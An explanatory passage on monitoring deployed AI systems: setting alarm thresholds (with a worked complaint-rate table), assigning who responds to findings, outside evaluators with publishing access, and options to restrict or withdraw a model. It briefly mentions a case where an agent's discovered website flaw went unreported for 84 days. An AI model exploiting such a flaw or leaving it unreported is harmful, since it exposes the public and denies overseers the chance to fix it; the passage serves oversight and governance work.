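A monitoring team, like a developer staging a release, needs to decide in advance which results it must act on. *The Singapore Consensus* describes risk thresholds as levels that require a specific response. Choosing these thresholds is harder for monitoring than for a single test, because a team that checks the same figure every week will eventually get a false alarm.

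Suppose a service gets ten serious complaints a week on average, and the weekly count varies at random (a Poisson distribution). The team wants to know if the true rate doubles to 20.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 complaints in a week | 93% | 1.2 weeks |
| 22 complaints in a week | about 4% | 2.8 weeks |

The higher threshold adds about a week and a half of delay but avoids nearly all the false alarms, so it is probably better for complaints about rudeness. If each complaint might involve a death, the team should use the lower threshold and accept that most alarms in an ordinary year will be false. The team could also use the lower threshold to start an investigation and the higher one to restrict the system.

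Somebody must also be responsible for responding to what monitoring finds. At Anthropic, a small number of designated staff review the conversations behind a suspicious Clio group and decide what to do. Accounts aren't banned automatically on the basis of Clio's groups. Under the new arrangement for business customers, the customer decides how to respond to an alert. That is sensible if an outsider has stolen the customer's password, but much less so if the customer is misusing the model.

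Outsiders can put pressure on a company that is slow to act. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. They can publish assessments of risks and incidents without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. This makes it harder for the company to keep a problem quiet, though being able to publish a warning gives them less power than being able to stop a release would.

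Finally, whoever makes the decision must be able to withdraw or restrict the system. The removal of GPT-4o showed that withdrawal can upset people who depend on a model, so the options should include smaller steps, such as switching off one tool or restoring an earlier version for some users. In the Medicare case, withdrawing the agent would not have been enough, because anyone else who found the flaw in the website could still have used it. Only Services Australia could fix the flaw, and nobody told the agency about it for 84 days.
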